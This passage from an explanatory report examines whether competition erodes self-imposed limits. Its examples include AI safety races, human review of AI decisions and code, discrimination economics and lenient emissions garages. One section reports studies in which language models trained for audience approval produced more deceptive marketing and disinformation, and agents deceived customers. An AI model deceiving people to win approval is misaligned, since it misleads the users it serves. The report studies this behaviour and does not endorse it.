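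| Market share kept by first firm | Unsafe products that testing catches | Each firm's payoff if both wait | Payoff for launching alone | Payoff for waiting alone | Each firm's payoff if both launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All | 22.5 | 17 | 18 | 17.5 | Both wait |
| 70% | All | 22.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | Both wait or both launch |
| 80% | All | 22.5 | 26 | 9 | 17.5 | Both launch |
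| 60% | Half | 1.9 | 17 | 18 | 17.5 | One launches, one waits |

With perfect testing, the firms do best collectively if both wait. But if the first firm to launch keeps 80% of the market, each does better by launching early, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If it keeps 70%, the firms are in a trust game, and each should wait only if it thinks the other is at least 80% likely to wait too. Choi and colleagues call the rush that can follow "FOMO-driven" (from "fear of missing out"). If the first firm keeps only 60%, neither has a reason to rush.

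Poor testing makes waiting less profitable. If both firms wait and then rely on a test that misses half of unsafe products, each expects to earn about 2, which is less than it would earn by launching at once. But if its competitor is going to launch, a firm does slightly better by waiting to see what happens. With other numbers, neither firm goes first, even though the two would earn more in total if one did. Competition can therefore make firms too cautious, at least from their own point of view.

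Choi and colleagues worked through the case where liability equals one period's profit and both periods count equally. When a product is only slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe, a race to the bottom can occur. As the chance that it is unsafe rises, the more likely problem is that too few firms launch early. Above 73%, no firm launches early, with or without a competitor. Races are more likely when the products are more similar, because two safe products will later have to share a market and each firm wants to claim its part first.

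These results depend heavily on the firm expecting to pay if something goes wrong. Otherwise, it would have no reason to wait, however dangerous its product was.

### Racing at a loss

In the example where both firms rush, each still expects to make money. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that firms may race even when they expect the technology to leave them worse off. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

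If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and AGI is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

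Suppose a race carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and the winner earns 20 if there is no catastrophe. A firm that stays out while others race expects to lose 30. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose 23. It would much prefer that nobody raced, because then it would lose nothing, but it can't bring that about alone.

The expected loss from catastrophe is 30 in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect", and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms rush ahead even when their expected payoff is negative. A loss that fell only on the firm responsible would not cancel, so private liability can slow the race in that model.

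The cancellation is exact only if the firm's own entry doesn't change the danger. In the calculation above, if joining raises the chance of catastrophe from 30% to more than about 36%, the firm does better to stay out even if the others continue. Since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that additional firms make the race more dangerous, "they will do it anyway" isn't enough to justify joining. A firm would also have to know how much it adds to the risk.

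Larger budgets do not necessarily make the race more dangerous. In one model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety.

### What one firm can achieve by holding back

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reports a common objection from inside the AI industry that a company slowing its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. People sometimes go further and call unilateral restraint pointless, which is true in the prisoner's dilemma between the two lenders. A lender that binds itself to keep its hearings gets nothing, while the other automates and collects 5. In the trust game, the same binding promise removes the other board's only reason to automate, and both lenders get 3.

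Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that commitment can help in a race too. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to invest more in safety and move more cautiously, its competitors should also slow down, and everyone may be better off. Firms in their model choose how fast to go, so a competitor can slow down somewhat without stopping.

Armstrong and colleagues did not study commitments, but their formulas show how one could work and which team would have to give something up. Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.2 in capability, e is 0.8, and both teams know this. Without a commitment, the leader takes precautions of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the trailing team binds itself to full precautions, the leader no longer fears being overtaken, so it takes full precautions too and still wins. The trailing team gives up a race it was going to lose,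 and its expected payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.2.

If the leader makes the commitment instead, the trailing team lowers its precautions to just under 0.8 and overtakes it. The chance of disaster still falls, to about 20%, which greatly benefits everyone else, but the leader's expected payoff drops from 0.25 to 0.16.

Gan is more pessimistic about how much rivals respond. In the paper's main scenario, three companies choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

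If only one company adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. One reason is that if one of three companies withdraws, the other two still race each other. Gan therefore doesn't contradict Bueno de Mesquita's team on whether rivals can slow down in response, but argues that the response falls well short of what a common rule would achieve and depends on how the prize is divided.

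A competitor may also hold back out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any moment. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leading firm will pause until safety research or its competitor catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both possible, much as in the trust game. A firm that pauses alone can rely partly on its competitor's wish to avoid disaster.

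Such restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Suppose the lenders play their prisoner's dilemma every year, and each keeps its limit until it discovers that the other has dropped its own, then drops its limit for good. A lender that cheats gets 5 a year until the other finds out, and 1 a year from then on. If discovery takes one year, keeping the limit is the better choice as long as the board values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes two years, the board must value next year's payoff at least about 71% as much as this year's.

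The arrangement works because each lender threatens to drop its limit if the other does. A lender that believes it must never reject anyone without a hearing can't make that threat, so its competitor can automate without fear of retaliation. An unconditional promise is therefore more useful for reassuring a competitor than for deterring one.

The case for a firm restraining itself alone depends mainly on why its competitor is cutting corners. If the competitor is doing so because it fears that firm, and it can see that the commitment is real, it has reason to cut fewer corners. One firm's restraint will change much less if the competitor simply wants to win or has several other firms close behind it.

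### From disasters to hearings and attention

These models are about safety and timing, but some of their reasoning applies easily to other limits. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team repeatedly lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others. Lenders could do the same if each gave its officers ten more cases a day whenever a competitor did, leaving the officers less and less time for each case.

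Much of the case for unilateral restraint relies on a disaster that would hurt every firm, so it applies less well to cases like automated loan refusals, where the harm falls on applicants. Competing lenders have no comparable self-interested reason to hold back, unless a scandal at one would make borrowers distrust them all. The lack of a shared disaster also weakens one argument for joining in, that a firm will suffer the harm whether or not it holds back, because a lender that keeps its hearings isn't hurt by refusals made elsewhere.

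Competition between lenders may also not be a race to the bottom. Suppose the second lender never cared about hearings, and would get a payoff of 4 if both lenders automated but only 3 if both kept their officers. It would be better off if both automated, so it would refuse an agreement to restore the limit.

A firm that delays a launch to test its product can also stop waiting when the tests are finished, whereas a lender that lets only its officers refuse applicants has to pay for their work every year. The lender can learn from watching a competitor whether the software makes bad loans, but not whether applicants deserve a hearing, because that doesn't depend on how the software performs. If going first brings little lasting advantage, however, the lender is like the firm in the table whose competitor would keep only 60% of the market, and it doesn't need to automate just because another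 lender might.

For excluded targets, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites recommendation algorithms and addictive content as an example of harm that healthy market competition failed to prevent. Whether this was a race to the bottom depends on what the companies wanted. Users have limited hours, so if two chat services both train their software to hold attention, they may end up with the same shares of those hours as before and less useful products. If the companies would rather sell a useful product, they are then in the same position as the lenders. But if both earn more from longer sessions, the companies have gained and only their users have lost. For the same reason, Choi and colleagues compare competition first with what would maximize the firms' joint profit and then with what would be best for society.

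Firms also find it harder to reassure each other when the limit is a target they promise not to optimize for. A lender can ask some of the applicants a competitor rejected whether they really got a hearing. But if a chat company promises not to train its models to increase the time users spend, outsiders rarely see the reward signals and product tests that would show whether it kept its word. Even a competitor that would gladly make the same promise may doubt that anyone is keeping it.

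## What does it cost to keep a decision human or leave a good unoptimized?

The argument that competition erodes limits assumes that an organization performs worse with a limit than it would without one. For decisions reserved for people, researchers can test this by giving the same cases to people alone, to software alone, and to people who see the software's advice. If a lender's officers decide whether to refuse applicants after seeing the software's score, the difference in accuracy between the software alone and the officers with its advice is what the lender loses or gains by letting them make the final decision.

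### Who should have the last word?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. To compare experiments that used different scores, they divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, an effect of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

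People with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI working alone, whichever was better. An organisation that cared only about the measured score would usually have done better using only the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and participant pool.

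| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Over 1,000 hotel reviews, giving people the final decision adds 40 mistakes compared with using the AI alone, and refusing to use AI at all adds 180. In the bird task, removing people would add 170 mistakes, so a rule that kept them involved would improve performance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

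The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI lowered performance by 0.27 in tasks where participants chose among fixed options, and raised it by 0.19 in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. A loan refusal is a choice among fixed options, so the 0.27 drop is the relevant figure.

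Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, with 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

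The loss of 0.35 is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show that the loss from involving humans has grown. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests a way to reduce the loss. The lender could let software assess income and debts while an officer finds out what isn't in the file, such as a new job or an illness that has ended. The finding about dividing tasks is exploratory, and other features of those experiments may explain it.

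The lender can't tell from these averages what its own limit costs. Its officers might resemble the participants who looked at birds or the ones who looked at hotel reviews. Finding out is unusually hard for refusals, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. It would have to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repaid. That would measure only the accuracy of its officers' decisions, and the lender would still have to decide how much a hearing is worth.

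### When work arrives faster than people can check it

Human decisions can be slower as well as less accurate. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. A colleague usually reviews each change before it goes into the product.

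*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from about 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44. AI may not account for all of that increase. After adjusting for whatever affected all developers in the same month, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

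The company made 3.1 times as many changes as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of changes with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without any comment stayed at about half.

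These figures give a rough idea of what the company would have lost by keeping the old standard. The number of changes grew to a little over three times its earlier level, while the share reviewed with comments fell by about half. Reviews with comments therefore rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. If the company had insisted on comments for 39% of changes, and reviewers had written no more than they did, total output could have grown to about 1.7 times its earlier level instead of 3.1. The company would have given up nearly half of its changes, although a count of changes doesn't measure their value.

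The company hadn't promised that a person would review everything, so it didn't break a limit. But a lender could weaken its promise in the same way, by letting applications grow faster than its staff of loan officers.

Open-source software shows a similar pattern, although the cause is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with such traces. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produce it. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before any detectable AI use, to below 30%. Because their rate was already low, part of the difference between them and other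 contributors reflects who they are or what they work on. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most changes people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

Developers' output at the software company rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools and roughly doubled after nine months of use, though some of the increase may reflect productive developers using the tools more. A firm that tries automation for a month and sees little benefit may therefore underestimate what its rivals will gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older parts. The researchers regard the company as close to a best case, since it gave its engineers unlimited access to the tools.

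### Failures that averages miss

Less human review did not visibly damage the company's code. The share of changes that engineers withdrew did not rise, and neither did the ratio of bug fixes to new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary. The researchers caution that these measures don't capture incidents, undiscovered defects or code that becomes hard to maintain, so they can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

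The experiments on human decisions have a similar limitation. Some experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis scored participants on as few as 15 images, and others on as many as 500. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 cases would rarely appear in either, however serious it was.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the lender's officers cost it $100,000 a year in wages and worse decisions. They also reduce, from 4% to 1%, the yearly chance that a faulty software update causes the lender to refuse thousands of good applicants, a failure that would cost it $5 million. The officers then save the lender an average of $150,000 a year, which is more than they cost. But a rival without officers has about a two-thirds chance of going ten years without such a failure, and during that time it would appear to have made the better choice.

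The calculation assumes that officers would notice the failure and that the lender would bear its cost. Officers who approve the software's answers without comment might not notice it, and the lender would then pay their wages and get no protection. If the wrongly refused applicants would bear the cost instead, the officers still prevent the harm, but the lender saves no money.

### What a rival gains by optimizing for approval

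A competitor that refuses to optimize for a target gives up whatever a rival gains by doing so. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured such a gain in a simulation. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they trained the models on 1,024 products, candidates or stories and tested them on another 1,024.

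During training, the model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for misleading claims and other harmful content.

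In El and Zou's main results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These changes appeared even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

"Sales up 6.3%" means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be an even match. The deception figures are relative increases from low starting rates. The paired figures for sales and elections also combine results from different models or training methods. For example, the 6.3% comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misleading claims by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback. The table pairs each gain with the same model's change in false or misleading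 messages after text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

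Deception rose in five of the six rows, but it can't explain most of the gains. Training Llama for sales added about three misleading pitches per thousand. Even if those pitches had won every contest instead of half, they would have raised its success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, and it rose by almost 6. By the same calculation, deception explains at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained on social media.

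A firm that trained its model on customers' preferences but discarded misleading pitches might keep most of the advantage that the training gives. If it refused to train on those preferences at all, it would lose about 56 contests in 100 to a rival that did. But this kind of filtering works only for harms that a checker can spot. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but vague praise can mislead a customer without stating anything false. A chat company that worries about taking up too much of its users' time can't protect them by filtering individual messages, since each one may be harmless.

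Experiments with simulated audiences can show that training a model for approval changes it in ways nobody asked for, but not how a real market would respond. Simulated customers spend no money, so they never return a product or warn a friend about the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which might reduce the deception.

Human participants compared pairs of descriptions and chose the trained Llama model's version as more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. But nobody actually bought anything, and there was no such test for elections or social media.

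The increases in deception were less consistent across experiments than the gains in approval. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A commentary, *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, calls the use of a few simulated personas to represent large audiences a significant limitation.

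There seems to be no direct replication. The closest related test, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), covers AI agents whose employer's interests conflict with a customer's, as when a customer is owed a refund. One model deceived customers in 21% of cases before training, 23–25% after training for business goals, and 17–18% after training for honesty. The training was small in scale, so it is unclear whether heavier commercial training would raise deception more. The results do suggest that a company can choose to lower the rate.

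### Facebook and the 50 million hours

Facebook gave up some of its users' attention in late 2017, when it began to show people fewer viral videos. Facebook (2018) reported that its changes had cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about 5% of the total, according to WGBH (2018), or around two minutes a day for each daily user.

The company's revenue that quarter was still 47% higher than a year earlier, at $12.97 billion, partly because the average price of an advertisement rose by 43%, as Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* noted. But revenue might have grown even faster without the change. If revenue had moved in proportion to time spent, the company would have lost about $680 million in the quarter. The true loss could have been much smaller if the missing videos carried few advertisements, or if having fewer places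 to advertise helped raise the price.

On the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said changes made to improve quality had contributed to a decline in daily use in some places. Computerworld reported that Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada fell from 185 million to 184 million over the quarter, although the worldwide total rose.

These losses came before Facebook's better-known change of January 2018, when it announced that it would favour posts from friends and family over those from brands and publishers, so the 50 million hours don't measure the losses from that change. Quartz reported that Facebook expected it to reduce engagement too, and that analysts tended to think it might hurt the company in the short term but was a good long-term decision. Zuckerberg also presented the changes as an investment that would make the business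 stronger over time. Because Facebook expected to benefit eventually, the changes don't show that it would accept a permanent loss.

Facebook could afford the experiment more easily than most companies because its operating profit that quarter was 57% of revenue. A small chat service could lose users to a close rival before any long-term benefit arrived. If it sells advertising, shorter sessions also leave it less ad space to sell.

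It is disputed how far the company, now called Meta, gave up time spent as a goal. In a deposition reported by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said that time spent had been a major goal, but that the company had focused on other measures since sometime in 2017. At a trial over social media addiction, a lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" projecting that the average user would spend 46 minutes a day on Instagram by 2026, up from 40 in 2023. According to Daily Journal, Zuckerberg denied that the milestones reflected an effort to maximize scrolling, and described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the product valuable. Projecting time spent is different from optimizing for it, but a company that treats longer use as a sign of value has little reason to limit it.

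### Where the cost is rising

Keeping a decision human can start to reduce accuracy as software improves, even if the people making the decision get no worse. Suppose the lender's officers catch half of the software's mistakes but also overturn 5% of its correct answers. If the software is right 73% of the time, the officers fix 13.5 mistakes per hundred cases and introduce fewer than four, which improves accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. If the software becomes right 98% of the time, they fix one mistake per hundred cases and introduce about five, which lowers accuracy by about 4 points.

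The figures are invented, but the pattern fits the experiments, where people improved results most when they were better than the AI and harmed them most when they were worse. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more of the decisions reserved for people will shift from ones they improve to ones they make worse. Peer-reviewed experiments take time to appear, so many of them test systems weaker than those now on sale and may understate how much is currently lost by keeping some decisions human.

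Officers could avoid much of this cost by overruling better software less often. But if a lender achieves this by discouraging disagreement, its limit becomes a formality in which officers sign off on the software's decisions. It would be better for officers to overrule the software only when an applicant gives them information the software didn't have. That information remains just as useful when the software becomes more accurate, unless the software can also ask applicants for it.

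The time people must spend is harder to limit, because AI can increase the amount of work much faster than an organisation can hire and train people to check it. The pressure is greatest where a person must check everything the AI produces, as with code. It is weaker where the number of decisions depends on something outside the organisation, such as how many people in a district want a loan.

There is less evidence on whether companies also give up more over time by refusing to optimize for a particular target. El and Zou trained only small models and did not test whether stronger ones gain more from the same training. In their results, the advantage depended on the market. Text feedback gave Qwen half a point in sales and 7.5 points on social media, so a company that refused to optimize for approval would have given up almost nothing in sales but a substantial lead on social media.

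## Do markets drive out firms that give up profit for a principle?

The case against keeping limits assumes that firms survive or fail according to their performance. Economists earlier made the same assumption about firms that give up profit for a much worse reason, discrimination. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker described employers with a "taste for discrimination", who will pay more or earn less to avoid working with people from a group they dislike.

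Suppose men earn $20 an hour and equally productive women earn $18. An employer who would pay up to $3 an hour more to avoid hiring women employs only men, and pays 11% more in wages than a competitor that employs only women. If wages make up half of the competitor's costs, the prejudiced employer's total costs are about 5.6% higher. The competitor can charge less or expand faster. In 1973 another economist, Kenneth Arrow, concluded that only the least discriminatory firms would survive in the long run.

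Becker's reasoning applies whether the preference is vile or admirable. The lender's hearings also cost money that a rival can keep or use to cut rates.

But a firm with higher costs doesn't have to close. In Weber and Zulehner's model (*Competition and Gender Prejudice*, 2010), a firm stays open as long as its owner expects to do better by continuing than by closing. An owner who could earn $500,000 a year but gives up $50,000 of it to indulge a prejudice has no need to close. Competition would first have to push profits down until the owner could no longer afford the prejudice.

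### Employers in New York and Austria

Hardly anyone had tested the prediction directly, because researchers rarely know which employers discriminate. Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, used an experiment she and her colleagues had run in New York City in 2004. Teams of one black, one white and one Latino young man applied in person for jobs at 170 businesses, with matched fictitious résumés. Employers called back or made an offer to 31% of the white applicants, 25% of the Latino applicants and 15% of the black applicants.

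In 2010, Pager used a national business database to check which of the 139 employers she had been able to match to it had closed. Of the 33 that had discriminated against the black applicant, 36% had closed, compared with 17% of the other 106. The difference remained when she took account of the employers' size, sales and industry.

Those percentages correspond to 12 closures among the discriminators and 18 among the rest. If two of the 12 had stayed open, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The cause is also uncertain. Pager points out that employers who hire on a "gut feeling" may also make poor decisions about investment and finance, so discrimination might be a sign of bad management and have little to do with the closures. A lender that adopts a limit after careful thought doesn't have that problem, so the New York figures may exaggerate the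 risk to it.

Despite their expensive preference, 21 of the 33 firms that discriminated were still in business after six years that included the 2008 financial crisis. Pager chose this period partly because recessions are especially hard on inefficient firms. On average, about 7% of the discriminating firms closed each year, compared with 3% of the others.

Weber and Zulehner studied far more firms but measured prejudice less directly. Their working paper, which became a journal article in 2014, followed 29,935 firms that opened in Austria between 1978 and 2003. They compared the share of women in each firm's early workforce with the average for its industry, and treated an unusually low share as a sign that the employer preferred men.

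The quarter of firms with the lowest relative share of women closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle. Firms with unusually many women did no better than those in the middle. The 18-month figure is rough because Weber and Zulehner calculated it from a median recorded lifetime of 6.25 years, and nearly half the firms were still open when the records ended.

A firm can also employ few women without discriminating. An impartial employer with five staff might easily hire one woman or four by chance. Such chance variation should make the link with survival weaker among small firms than among larger ones, and it was. Women are also more likely to work part-time, and the records didn't include working hours, but a weaker link remained in industries with little part-time work. Weber and Zulehner also looked at firms that had few women because few were available to hire. These firms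 seemed to close sooner too, which suggests that employing mostly men was itself costly, although the estimates were imprecise. Weber and Zulehner could not observe how good the managers were.

Among firms that lasted five years, those that started with the smallest share of women increased that share the most. Weber and Zulehner see this as employers giving way to market pressure, which would make it a case of abandonment. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because a firm that by chance starts with unusually few women will tend to move towards the average as it hires.

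Even if competition was hurting these employers, it did not end the discrimination. Women in Austria who worked full-time earned about 22% less than men in 2003–2005, and the gap had been roughly stable for decades. One possible explanation, from Weber and Zulehner's model, is that new prejudiced employers keep opening firms without knowing what their prejudice will cost.

Suppose a quarter of all new firms have a costly trait that shortens their lives by a quarter. If firms keep opening at a steady rate, a fifth of the firms in business at any time will have the trait. Competition could therefore shorten the lives of lenders that keep human hearings, yet the practice could remain nearly as common as before, as long as people kept founding such lenders.

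### How much inefficiency markets tolerate

Firms that compete in the same industry differ greatly in how much they produce from their staff, machines and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports that, within an American industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is more than five. Even the plants below the 10th percentile were in business when researchers measured them.

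A limit that reduces output by a few percent has a small effect by comparison. If productivity in an American industry follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a plant at the 50th percentile that adopts a rule reducing its output by 5% would fall to about the 42nd percentile.

Other differences between firms can easily outweigh a handicap of this size. Using a survey of 32,000 American plants, *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) found that management practices account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, twice as much as information technology. A well-run lender that pays for hearings could therefore have lower costs than a badly run one that automates everything.

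But Syverson also reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive, in virtually every country, period and industry that researchers have studied. And plants with low productivity often improve. A plant whose productivity is 20% below its industry's average in one year is typically about 12–16% below it the next. A plant can survive a bad year more easily than a permanent disadvantage, and a self-imposed limit reduces profit for as long as the firm keeps it.

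Higher profits may also take a long time to turn into growth. Pager describes an earlier study by Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, in which American manufacturing plants that employed more women were more profitable. If the market were rewarding these plants, they should have grown faster or been less likely to change hands. Five years of data showed neither, though that may have been too short a period.

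### Owners who give in before they fail

Becker's employer keeps paying for its preference until it has to close. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, considers an owner who gives in earlier. This owner values ethical conduct but buys less of it when income falls, as people do with restaurant meals. If competitors save money through a practice the owner disapproves of, they can cut their prices, which reduces the owner's profits and therefore the amount the owner will pay to avoid the practice.

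Suppose the lender makes $1 million a year after spending $100,000 on hearings, which is 9% of what it could earn without them. Its rivals then automate their refusals and lower their rates. The lender lowers its own rates to keep its borrowers, and its profit falls to $150,000. The hearings still cost $100,000, but that is now 40% of what it could earn without them. The board may care about applicants just as much as before and still decide that it can't afford the officers. The lender is still profitable when it abandons its limit, so a study of business closures would miss the change.

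In one of Shleifer's examples, a firm hires children and lowers its prices. Its competitors must then do the same, leave the market, or accept lower profits, which make them less willing to keep refusing to hire children. Competition spreads bribery in the same way, but only when the bribe saves the firm money. A firm that bribes an official to reduce its taxes can undercut honest competitors, and neither the firm nor the official has any reason to tell the police. If a firm has to bribe an official for a permit it was already entitled to, the bribe raises its costs and gives it a reason to complain.

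Pressure can also come from investors. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money more cheaply and buy other companies with their overvalued shares. Honest companies risked running out of money or being bought. A lender with no close competitor for borrowers could face similar pressure if it depended on investors who could switch to faster-growing lenders.

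Shleifer offers reasoning and examples but doesn't measure how much unethical conduct competition causes. He is fairly optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement. But he doubts that this happens soon enough to help individual firms. A subcontractor that refuses to hire children will probably go out of business before shoppers start to care.

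### Strict garages and lenient neighbours

Car emissions tests are a large-scale example of customers rewarding a firm for lowering its standards. New York State licenses private garages to run the tests. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that passes them may win their repair business, so both benefit from a lenient test and neither has a reason to report it.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more of the cars they tested, and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Leniency rose with each additional competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. Competition particularly reduced the number of very strict garages.

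Bennett and colleagues considered it very unlikely that garages with many competitors nearby were simply testing cleaner cars, partly because competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results are easiest to manipulate. For cars built before 1996, New York used a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can cheat by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car. In 2004 the state began testing newer cars through their onboard computers.

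New garages were the most likely to respond to competition by being lenient. They had few regular customers and poor odds of survival, so they had more to lose by failing a driver. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. Similarly, an established lender with loyal borrowers could probably keep its hearings for longer than a new lender that had to win every borrower from another lender.

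A strict garage is obeying the law, so its strictness isn't a self-imposed limit. But weak enforcement leaves garages a good deal of choice. Studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail.

Garages can also dilute a test by continuing to run it without enforcing its standard. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the stricter rule took effect. They also found a sudden drop in the distribution of results at the pass mark, as one would expect if inspectors were nudging cars across it. Anyone comparing only the written standards would have seen an improvement.

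Many states fix the price of an emissions test, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to encourage illegal leniency in such markets. The maker of a free chatbot can't lower its price either, so it has to attract users in other ways, such as training the chatbot to hold their attention. The comparison is only suggestive, because drivers know they want a lenient test, whereas many users would rather not have a chatbot that takes up more of their time.

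### Does competing make people behave worse?

The garages had money at stake, but competition might also make people less scrupulous in general. In one well-known experiment, participants were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs had mixed results.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested how much an experiment's design affects its result. They invited research teams to propose online experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior, and randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs they received. Of these, 45 went ahead, with 18,123 participants in total. In each experiment, some participants competed and others did not.

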